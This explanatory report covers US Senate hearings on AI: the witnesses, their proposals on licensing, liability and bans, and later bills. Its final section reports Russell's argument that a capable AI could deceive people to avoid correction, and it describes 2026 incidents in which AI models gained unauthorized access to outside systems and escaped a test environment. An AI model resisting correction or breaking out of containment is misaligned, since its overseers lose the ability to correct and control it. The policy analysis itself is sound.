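# Academics and advocates as expert witnesses at US Senate hearings on AI

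## Who has testified on AI, and how often?

At committee hearings, United States senators publicly question outsiders about problems they may want to legislate on. The Senate held its first hearing devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2016. Since then, the Judiciary and Commerce committees have held many more. They have called company executives, professors, advocates and former AI company employees to explain the technology and say what Congress should do about it.

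The best-known outside experts are six academics. Four of them testified in 2023: Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and Hany Farid, a Berkeley specialist in detecting faked images, testified in 2024. The committees' records list each of the six at one AI hearing. Most of the witnesses who testified at a second hearing were from industry.

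### How a hearing works

Witnesses need an invitation to testify. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committees generally try to get a range of views, but they are free to invite only one side. If most of the minority party's members on the committee ask before the hearing ends, they may call their own witnesses on at least one day. They seldom invoke this rule formally, because members of the two parties typically agree on the witness list. A committee can subpoena someone who refuses to come, though most people welcome the chance to publicize their views.

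The witness first files written testimony, a prepared statement for the record, normally at least a day ahead. Committees seldom limit its length, and it is usually more exact than the short summary the witness then gives aloud. Senators ask questions in turn, often alternating between the parties. According to the Congressional Research Service's second *Senate Committee Hearings* guide (2026), on witness testimony, some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until every senator has had a turn. Afterwards, senators can send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. Senator Richard Blumenthal did this after a 2019 hearing on persuasive technology, and two witnesses' answers are in the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019).

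Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at hearings on legislation, but the Judiciary Committee does so by custom. Blumenthal, who chaired its subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law in 2023, swore in Marcus and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, before they spoke that May. An oath probably has limited effect on this subject, since much of what senators wanted was forecasts.

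Senate rules give the Judiciary Committee the courts, civil liberties, copyright, patents and antitrust. For AI, that covers who can sue a company, what counts as a crime, and whether training a system on books or music infringes copyright. The Commerce Committee has communications, consumer protection, science policy and technical standards, so it tends to handle privacy rules for businesses and research programs. The committees' work overlaps, and both have taken up deepfakes, which are images, recordings or video that AI makes or alters to look or sound real. Commerce addressed them as a fraud problem in November 2024, and Judiciary's technology subcommittee held a hearing on them on May 21, 2025. The May date comes from POPVOX's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), an index entry for the published record.

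### What the first witnesses wanted

On November 30, 2016, Senator Ted Cruz chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence," a hearing of the Commerce subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. His office called it the first hearing in Congress devoted solely to AI in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. His opening statement warned against ceding leadership to China and Russia. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) named five witnesses, including Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research lab; Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a small non-profit.

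Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, asked for public research money, including for work on AI's social effects. He also wanted easier access to government data, ethics guidelines written jointly with industry, privacy protection that would not limit innovation, and training for workers. He warned of biased data in tools that advise judges on bail, systems that shift people's beliefs without their noticing, and computers that can infer private facts from harmless-looking data. For most of these dangers, he recommended more research.

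Moore (2016) was mainly concerned with AI talent. He wrote that the country was in an international "war for talent" and that a graduate with expert AI training added $5 million to $10 million to a company's bottom line. He suggested multi-year "star grants" to keep the top 100 researchers in universities, more graduate fellowships, and public contests on hard problems. He also discussed regulation, mostly the need to modernize it so that American inventions would not take root abroad.

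Brockman made six recommendations, three of which concerned research funding or the number and diversity of researchers. He put unclassified federal spending on AI at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and cited evidence that the best level of basic research funding would be two to four times actual spending. In two others, he asked the government to measure AI progress, through competitions and by monitoring the field. In the last, he asked officials to meet companies regularly so that both would know what safety issues to watch for. He also assured senators that industry labs were publishing everything they discovered, though they soon stopped doing so.

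*Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, a same-day account from the Computing Research Association (CRA), reported that the request senators heard most was for federal funding of basic research. A reader might discount that because the CRA speaks for departments and labs that depend partly on such funding, and Moore sat on its government affairs committee, but the written statements support it. None of the three men asked for a license, a new liability rule or a ban. When Cruz raised Elon Musk's fear of "summoning the demon", the panel agreed that no threat was imminent but that it was time to start thinking about one.

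### From algorithms to chatbots and back to competition

The Senate Commerce Committee's next AI hearing had a similar focus. Its notice, *Committee Announces Hearing to Examine the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), listed two computer scientists, Cindy Bethel of Mississippi State and Edward Felten of Princeton, along with a think-tank vice president, an IBM research executive and Victoria Espinel, who heads a software trade group. The committee added Felten only a week before the hearing.

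By 2019 the senators' focus had shifted to what social media does to its users. The Senate Commerce Committee's notice for its June 25 hearing that year, *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), listed two advocates: Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They testified alongside a Google manager and Stephen Wolfram, who runs a software company. At a Judiciary Committee hearing on April 27, 2021, Harris and the Harvard researcher Joan Donovan appeared with policy staff from the platforms (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Algorithms and Amplification*). Machine learning was relevant to both hearings because it determines what a feed shows next, but the senators mainly asked about addiction, children and polarization.

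ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI itself a hearing topic again. Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, on general rules, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former insiders. Marcus testified alongside Altman at the first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists Russell, Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as witnesses for the second, on July 25, 2023. Hartzog testified at the third.

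Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. She concludes that participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and that their account of AI made stricter rules look infeasible or even un-American. The first claim seems too strong, since eight of the 21 spoke for technology companies. Five others were academics, three represented news and broadcasting businesses, one was a state election official, and four were former industry insiders. Counting the insiders as industry gives a majority of 12, but several of them were there to criticize the companies they had left. Her second claim, about whose framing prevailed, does not depend on these counts.

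The Commerce Committee held hearings on narrower topics: AI transparency on September 12, 2023, the same day as Hartzog's hearing; privacy in July 2024, with Calo; and AI-enabled fraud on November 19, 2024. Farid and Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports both testified at the fraud hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-738*, also lists Farid as a witness.

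Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Cruz became chair of the full Commerce Committee. His May 8 hearing was about competition with China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) listed four witnesses, none of them an academic or advocate: Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) reported that the four urged a hands-off approach, a marked shift for Altman among others. Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The Judiciary Committee changed less. Besides the deepfakes session, one of its subcommittees heard in September 2025 from parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides or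 self-harm.

The 2026 record is thinner. On March 3, a Commerce subcommittee held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes industry witnesses presenting AI as an answer to labor shortages, though Muro (2026), a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank, also testified. Critics testified before other committees. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records testimony on June 11 about the risks the AI industry poses to the economy.

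Figures for both chambers of Congress show the same trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 AI-related witnesses in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share rose from 13 to 37 percent, making it the largest group, while academia's fell to 15 percent. The 13 percent figure must come from another year or another way of counting, because it cannot be a share of five people.

### Who came back

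The table covers the six academics and the two advocates with more than one relevant appearance. It leaves out House testimony, such as Farid's on October 16, 2019, about making the internet safer for consumers. *Congressional Digest* reprinted his remarks as *Holding Tech Companies Accountable* (2020).

| Witness | Date | Senate committee | Hearing | Subject | AI hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
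| Gary Marcus | May 16, 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence | General AI rules | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | July 25, 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Regulation and advanced AI | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 25, 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation | Regulation and advanced AI | Yes |
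| Woodrow Hartzog | Feb. 27, 2019 | Commerce | Policy Principles for a Federal Data Privacy Framework | Privacy law | No |
| Woodrow Hartzog | Sept. 12, 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | AI legislation | Yes |
| Ryan Calo | March 20, 2013 | Judiciary | The Future of Drones in America | Drones and privacy | No |
| Ryan Calo | Nov. 16, 2016 | Commerce | Exploring Augmented Reality | Augmented reality | No |
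| Ryan Calo | July 11, 2024 | Commerce | The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant | Privacy and AI | Yes |
| Hany Farid | March 8, 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee | Platform Accountability: Gonzalez and Reform | Platforms' legal immunity | No |
| Hany Farid | Nov. 19, 2024 | Commerce subcommittee | Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams | AI fraud | Yes |
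| Tristan Harris | June 25, 2019 | Commerce subcommittee | Optimizing for Engagement | Persuasive technology | Partly |
| Tristan Harris | April 27, 2021 | Judiciary subcommittee | Algorithms and Amplification | Social media algorithms | Partly |
| Justin Brookman | Nov. 19, 2024 | Commerce subcommittee | Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams | AI fraud | Yes |
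| Justin Brookman | May 21, 2025 | Judiciary subcommittee | The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: AI-Generated Deepfakes in 2025 | Deepfakes | Yes |

Marcus, Russell and Bengio each testified only once. Hartzog, Calo and Farid were repeat witnesses only if one counts hearings on other technology questions. Harris testified twice, both times about social media and before ChatGPT existed. (The Harris who testified at the 2024 insiders' hearing was David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.) Brookman, though much less famous than any of them, comes closer to being a regular witness on AI. Among industry witnesses, Altman and Smith each testified in 2023 and 2025, and Espinel testified in 2017 and at the 2023 transparency hearing.

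It is easy to overcount Russell's Senate testimony, because he also took part in one of the AI forums that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran in late 2023. The forums were closed meetings that no committee convened, so they were not hearings. Russell's written statement to the December 6 forum, on risk and "doomsday scenarios", drew partly on his July testimony (Russell, 2023).

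### How committees choose, and what they learn

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, is the fullest study of congressional witnesses. It covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018 and sorts the witnesses by employer. Federal officials made up about 25 percent, corporate witnesses 9 percent, and witnesses from think tanks and universities together a little over 8 percent.

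Their main tests use House hearings on legislation. Committees exploring a subject without a bill called relatively more researchers, officials and corporations. When there was a bill, they turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups, who could tell them how the affected people would react. They also looked at what happened after Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house source of scientific advice, in 1995. In the two committees that had relied on the office most, the share of witnesses from research organizations fell by at least 24 percent, perhaps because staff no longer had anyone to help find them.

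To see what committees learn, Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. A word count also cannot be used to distinguish a sound analysis from a jargon-filled one.

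The study only partly explains the all-executive panel of May 2025. Its findings would lead one to expect corporate witnesses at a hearing with no bill attached, but also professors. It also found that researchers' share rises by about two percentage points when the president's party does not control the chamber. That cannot explain the change in the Senate, because the president's party controlled it in both 2024 and 2025. In the House, the share of researchers did not depend on which party had the majority. The remaining explanation is the chair's discretion over whom to invite, and Cruz had announced the hearing as a search for ways to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain".

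## Should AI companies need a license, pay for harm or face bans?

Witnesses in 2023 proposed to senators three main ways to control AI companies. Under licensing, a company would need government permission before it built or released certain AI systems. Liability would make a company pay for the harm its products cause. A bright-line rule would ban a practice in every case. Marcus argued mainly for licensing. Hartzog supported it too, but he put more weight on bans and on legal duties to the people AI systems affect.

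### A drug trial for chatbots

On May 16, 2023, Marcus told the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee that current systems were unreliable and that nobody could guarantee their safety. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another, which its maker had offered to millions of children, coached a tester who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a man of 31. These cases don't show how common such failures were, and Marcus's deeper complaint was that outsiders could not find out. A model may answer a test question well because it has memorized the answer, and only someone who knows the training data can tell. OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on.

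Marcus summed up the companies' preferred plan as "Trust us" and argued against it by citing OpenAI, which had begun by promising to work free of any need for financial return and seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. He had turned from technical writing to policy because of Microsoft's release of a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, which urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Marcus would have withdrawn it temporarily, but Microsoft did not. At the Senate Judiciary Committee's September hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that only 20,000 people had access at the time, that the reporter had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that engineers fixed it the next day. This is a fair defense of small releases, which Marcus also favored, but Microsoft alone decided how serious the fault was.

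Senator John Kennedy asked each May witness for two or three specific rules in plain English. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for medicines. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them, and public money for research on trustworthy AI. Kennedy was not sure he agreed with the first idea but called it "a good one."

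Marcus (2023) gave the details four weeks later in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A small release for research would need little more than registration. Before a large one, the company would have to submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or safeguards. After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the government could compel the company to cooperate. Every deployed generative system would need a license and a watermark so that investigators could trace harm to it. Marcus also wanted companies to train on copyrighted work only with the owner's consent. After perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose legal access to such work.

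Senator Richard Durbin asked which existing agency could oversee AI. Marcus said that several, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could handle parts of the problem, but that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organization because the risks were too many and the technology was changing too quickly for each agency to manage alone. He also hoped for an international body, arguing that companies would not want to train a separate expensive model for each of 190 countries. He said it was "over my pay grade" when Durbin asked how such a body would get its authority.

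Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license. Marcus and Altman agreed that AI needed an agency. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, was more guarded, warning that Congress could create ten agencies but companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific staff. Marcus's plan is especially vulnerable to this problem because the experts who could judge a safety case are the people AI companies most want to hire.

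### Is licensing workable?

The third witness in May, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, proposed "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess how systems for those uses could affect the public, including how they did on tests for bias, and attest that they had done so. When Graham pressed her on whether AI needed a new agency, she said she did not think so, but she allowed that some tools might need a license. Her approach probably suited IBM, which sells to other businesses, since much of the burden would fall on whoever deployed a tool.

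The FDA comparison has a weakness. A drug trial tests a stated dose against a stated disease, but a chatbot's maker cannot list everything that users will ask of it, so an examiner has no obvious point at which to stop testing. Senator Mazie Hirono saw the same fact as a problem for IBM's proposal to regulate uses: one tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses gives its developer little to do in advance. Both objections seem right, and they suggest reviewing a general model for a short list of severe dangers and leaving other risks to rules for hospitals, lenders and employers.

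Congress would still have to decide which systems need a license. Senator Jon Ossoff asked about this at both hearings. Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computing power used in training, but he preferred to test what a model can do, such as whether it could help create new biological agents. Marcus focused on how many people a system would reach. He was comfortable with releases to a million or even 10 million people, but not to 100 million without outside review.

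A test based on reach would miss some of the worst cases. Smith asked Ossoff to imagine a small open-source model that did only four things well, one of which was to help someone create a virus. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, added that the parameters of even very large models fit on a USB drive and that people could train models in any country. He concluded that governments could regulate use but would struggle to regulate creation. A test based on reach would also have missed one of Marcus's own examples at first, because it did not start with 100 million users. He said he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a program that let a model act on the internet by itself, which an outsider had built within weeks of OpenAI's release of plugins for ChatGPT.

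Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, went further in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that training was becoming too cheap for a government to control who builds models, and that licenses would concentrate the market in a few firms. The witnesses also worried about market concentration. Altman said a large company could carry burdens a start-up could not. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms come to control the regulator, and of rules that looked serious but only kept small competitors out.

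Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, answered the complaint about the burden of regulation by pointing to restaurants. An American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, plus mandatory training for every employee, yet about 50,000 new ones open each year. The figures show that permits and a lively market can coexist, but they leave out would-be owners who gave up and are little evidence of whether an AI license would work. Health inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, whereas Russell conceded that nobody could yet write a test that would exclude only the AI systems that threaten human survival. The comparison best fits the measures he was defending at that point, licensing providers and registering their hardware, software and possibly their largest training runs. These are much lighter than a full safety case, though he also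 wanted companies to prove that their systems met basic safety requirements and to withdraw any that broke them.

In 2023, Altman told Kennedy that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for the most capable systems. He told Hirono that he meant future systems, not the models of the day. But in May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Senators may have learned less from his 2023 answer than they thought, because models had become more capable by 2025, which by his earlier reasoning should have strengthened the case for a license.

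### Who pays when a chatbot does harm?

Senator Josh Hawley distrusted the idea of an agency because he thought the industry usually ends up controlling its regulator. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked witnesses at the Senate Judiciary Committee's May hearing. He proposed a private right of action, which would let individuals sue under a new federal law without waiting for the government.

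Several senators were thinking of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most suits over what their users post. Graham explained the law's original logic by comparing platforms to a billboard company, which can't be sued when someone puts a slander on its billboard, though the author can. He thought platforms had abused the protection, and described a mother who reports three times that bullies are using an app to torment her child, gets no reply, and cannot sue after the child's suicide.

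Marcus replied that reproducing content and generating it are fundamentally different. A chatbot composes its own sentences rather than carrying a user's, as a social network does, so the company behind it looks more like the author of a message than the owner of the billboard that displays it. Altman said that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230 and that the law was not the right framework. The distinction is less clear when a chatbot quotes a web page or repeats a falsehood that the user typed in. Marcus told Hawley that the law was unsettled and called a statute excluding generative AI from Section 230 "an important start."

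Marcus did not think that lawsuits could replace an agency, because a case can take a decade or more and existing law deals poorly with a person who uses AI to produce billions of pieces of misinformation, each of which does little damage. Hawley answered that the threat of a $100 billion suit would change a company's behavior long before a verdict. That is a good reply where a victim can prove a large loss, but it is weaker for the diffuse harm Marcus described, which may leave no single person with a case worth bringing.

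Marcus therefore asked for a new framework to hold companies responsible for harm they cause indirectly, when people use their tools to mass-produce harmful misinformation or run large numbers of bots that commit cybercrimes. He did not say how much responsibility companies should bear, which is hard to decide. Companies may stop selling useful tools if they have to pay for every crime their customers commit, but they will almost never pay if they are liable only for crimes they intended. Montgomery's suggestion of a duty to take reasonable care falls between these two standards.

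Removing legal immunity also does not guarantee that a lawsuit will succeed. Russell had told senators about a radio host who was suing OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in that case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, under ordinary defamation law. The same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Altman had asked Hawley whether people could not already sue; they could, but their chances of success varied widely.

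### Hartzog against half measures

Hartzog (2023) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 12, 2023, about the policies that companies themselves tend to recommend. His *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* called them half measures, which are useful but do not bind companies enough to protect people. When Blumenthal raised election deepfakes, Hartzog said that a half measure gives the illusion that lawmakers have done enough but does not disrupt the business model that caused the trouble.

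He named four. Transparency lets people learn that a system is judging them but gives them no power to change the result. Reducing bias is worthwhile, but a system that works equally well on everyone can be a better tool for controlling them. Companies can easily adopt ethics principles that nobody can enforce, and they tend to renounce practices they were not making money from. Individual control, such as consent forms and rights over one's data, leaves people clicking "I agree" on choices the company designed.

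Hartzog developed the argument in a later essay with Richards and two other co-authors. *Against AI Half Measures* gives the example of a California law from October 2023 that requires the state to list the high-risk automated systems its agencies use. The list must describe the measures taken against bias and other risks, "if any," so an agency that has taken none can apparently comply by reporting that. The essay also discusses privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations analyze data while revealing less about individuals. These can prevent leaks, but they do not help if the purpose of the analysis is harmful. Hartzog and his co-authors would keep most half measures and build on them.

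As a full measure, Hartzog first wanted Congress to stop treating AI as neutral. He thought the common advice to regulate uses and not technology, IBM's position in May, rested on this mistake. He argued that a design makes some actions easier and others harder, so the law should hold developers responsible for dangerous designs, as it already does for defective products.

Hartzog next proposed duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that no contract could waive. A duty of loyalty would forbid companies from using people's data or trust against their interests. American law has long imposed such duties where one side depends on the other's greater knowledge, as a client depends on a lawyer. Hartzog would also require data minimization, which limits companies to collecting and using only the data they need for a stated purpose. He supported licensing as well, because it requires a company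 to justify a system before release instead of leaving the public to prove harm afterwards.

Finally, he wanted bans on practices including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, unconstrained face recognition, and hiring or firing by machine alone. He argued that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a system should exist at all.

Hartzog's main example was face recognition. Lawmakers and companies had responded to it with all four half measures: disclosure, written principles, work on the error rates for different groups, and consent requirements. Meanwhile, companies collected faces from the open web, arguing that the pictures were "publicly available." None of the measures stopped face recognition itself. A notice does not help someone who has to walk past the camera, and better accuracy makes the camera more useful to whoever is watching. Consent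 meant little to people who did not know that a company had copied their photographs. Some large firms held back, which left the market to others. Hartzog's rules would limit scraping, cutting off much of the supply of faces, and would ban companies from identifying people at a distance in public places.

The face-scraping example supports Hartzog's bans better than his duty of loyalty. Loyalty arises within a relationship, and people whose faces a stranger has scraped have no relationship with the scraper. The duty fits a chatbot and its user much better. Even there, it faces a serious objection that Lina Khan and David Pozen raised against a closely related proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and a firm that makes money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers cannot easily be loyal to both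 shareholders and users. A strict duty would outlaw that business, while a mild one would legitimize it. Hartzog would accept outlawing it, since he recommended the duty as the most direct way to attack business models that betray trust. If Congress makes the same choice, it should say which practices it means to end. Otherwise judges will decide after years of litigation, and companies will be unsure of the rules in the meantime.

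Several speakers at the hearing used the phrase "half measures." Smith endorsed it on behalf of Microsoft. When Hirono said she was not sure what it meant for a technology with so many uses, Smith replied that everyone could at least agree half measures were not good enough. Hartzog himself found it harder to draw clear lines around speech. He supported prohibiting deceptive AI content in election ads, but later in the hearing said he was nervous about banning political speech too broadly.

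### From a framework to licensing in practice

Blumenthal and Hawley had published a bipartisan framework a few days before Hartzog spoke. As Blumenthal summarized it for the Senate Judiciary Committee, companies developing high-risk AI would need a license, and an independent body with its own expertise would oversee them. Companies would disclose the limits of their models and give researchers access to data. Federal officials, state attorneys general and private citizens could all enforce the rules. The framework combined the agency Marcus wanted with the lawsuits Hawley wanted, but left out most of the bans Hartzog wanted. Smith praised it, while Dally preferred to tie any license to the risk of the application. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Kennedy thought Congress was not nearly ready and would take "baby steps." Congress did not enact the framework that year.

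The two senators had already proposed a narrower bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, in June 2023. It would have removed the shield from claims involving generative AI. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, but Cruz objected. In September 2025, Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the same month. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to put them through a testing program at the Department of Energy before release.

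The executive branch acted first. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

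This weakens the claim that licensing is unworkable, at least for the few companies with the strongest models. It is still far from Marcus's proposal, in which outside scientists would have judged a safety case and asked for changes. In early November, officials would not disclose information about the program, according to *The Information*'s *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, companies cannot easily prepare for the test, and the public cannot tell whether it is any good.

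Congress may yet write the rules down. *Transformer* (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three federal proposals, none of them law as of December 4. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models, the most capable ones, and block dangerous releases. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most on the questions that divided the 2023 witnesses:

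| Proposal | Licensing and standards | Liability and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, but the regulator could block dangerous models | – |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval required before release of an advanced model | – |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties; government evaluators inside companies |

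Schiff's bill is closest to the license Marcus and Altman endorsed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability, but it addresses unintended model behavior, whereas Marcus also worried about people deliberately using models to do harm. The act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three proposals concern frontier models, but most of the practices Hartzog wanted to ban, such as predictive policing and automated firing, do not require such models.

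## Could AI escape human control, and what should Congress do about it?

On July 25, 2023, Russell and Bengio warned the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee that people might lose control of AI altogether, a different worry from those Marcus and Hartzog raised that year. Both professors thought that AI could overtake human abilities within years or decades and that nobody knew how to keep such a system safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the third witness, shared the concern but spent more of his time on biological weapons.

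### From King Midas to chatbots

Russell began by explaining that AI researchers consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate, and the machine finds a way to reach it. The arrangement fails when people specify the wrong objective. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

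Russell's example was social media. Companies trained algorithms to maximize clicks, and it is easier to choose content that predictable users will click on. An algorithm can therefore get more clicks by changing users' tastes, perhaps toward more extreme and so more predictable views. Russell had theory and simulations to support this but no large experiment, because the platforms would not share their data. His example is therefore more useful for explaining the danger than as evidence that the harm occurred.

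A wrong objective becomes more dangerous as an AI system becomes more capable. A simple recommendation algorithm cannot stop engineers from correcting it, but a more capable system could work out that correction would keep it from reaching its objective, and might deceive people or acquire resources to avoid being corrected. It would not need consciousness or a robot body, since software can already send email, buy things and hire people.

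Russell thought the problem was worse with language models because nobody chooses their objectives directly. The models learn to imitate human writing, and may also pick up the purposes people write for, such as persuading, selling, winning office or finding a spouse. Russell cited Sydney, the Bing chatbot in Marcus's testimony, which kept returning to its declarations of love however often the reporter changed the subject. This is the most speculative step in his argument, because Sydney may simply have continued a conversation that had come to read like a love story, without any lasting goal. Much of Russell's complaint was that researchers could not inspect the model well enough to tell which explanation was right.

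He acknowledged that researchers had no test that singled out the systems threatening human survival and could not identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. Regulators can require a standard safe design for nuclear plants, but he said none existed for AI. He compared existing safety training to a reactor that leaks continuously and explodes frequently.

### Would recalls pay for safety research?

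Russell proposed forbidding a few kinds of behavior in every system, including self-replication, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists build biological weapons and defaming real people. Companies would need a shutdown mechanism that worked on a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if the system replicated itself or broke into other computers. A system that broke a rule would leave the market until its maker could show that it would never do so again. Russell said a system could meet all these requirements and still be dangerous.

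He expected recalls to solve the problem of funding research into how AI systems work. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build AGI, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for all its fields. (His written testimony gave $20 billion for the first three months of 2023, or about $6.7 billion a month.) No government agency could match that spending. But a company that a recall might put out of business would have a strong reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems, or on redesigning them so that they could be understood.

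A company would struggle to show that its system will "never" fail. If it ran a million independent tests and saw no failures, it could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below three in a million, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of tests. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that users ask the same sort of questions as the testers, but attackers look for questions the testers missed. A mathematical proof from the system's design would be stronger evidence, but Russell's own account of the field implies that no company could supply one for a large language model.

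Taken literally, Russell's rule against defamation would probably have shut down every major chatbot in 2023. He seemed willing to accept this, writing "so be it" if a provider cannot show that its system meets the safety criteria. Congress could keep much of the incentive with a less absolute condition that required the company to find the cause of a failure, fix it and show that failures had fallen below a stated limit. The limit could be far stricter for self-replication than for a false statement about someone.

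Amodei wanted safety tests before release, some of them run by outside and government experts, but he warned that the science of testing was in its infancy. Companies could not easily find all of a system's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely. If nobody could measure the danger, he said, regulation would become a "rubber stamp". He supported recalls because tests would sooner or later pass an unsafe system. Weak tests also make it hard to decide when a recalled system may return, because a test that missed the problem once may miss it again. The federal money he requested for measurement research was therefore as important to Russell's plan as to his own.

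A company can recall a chatbot that runs on its own computers by switching it off, but it cannot retrieve one that people have downloaded. For downloaded models, Russell proposed computer chips that would run software only if it came with a proof of safety that the chip could check. He conceded that this would be a huge change for governments, industry and users.

### The break-ins of 2026

Three years later, AI models did one of the things on Russell's list. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Nine days before that report was published, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment.

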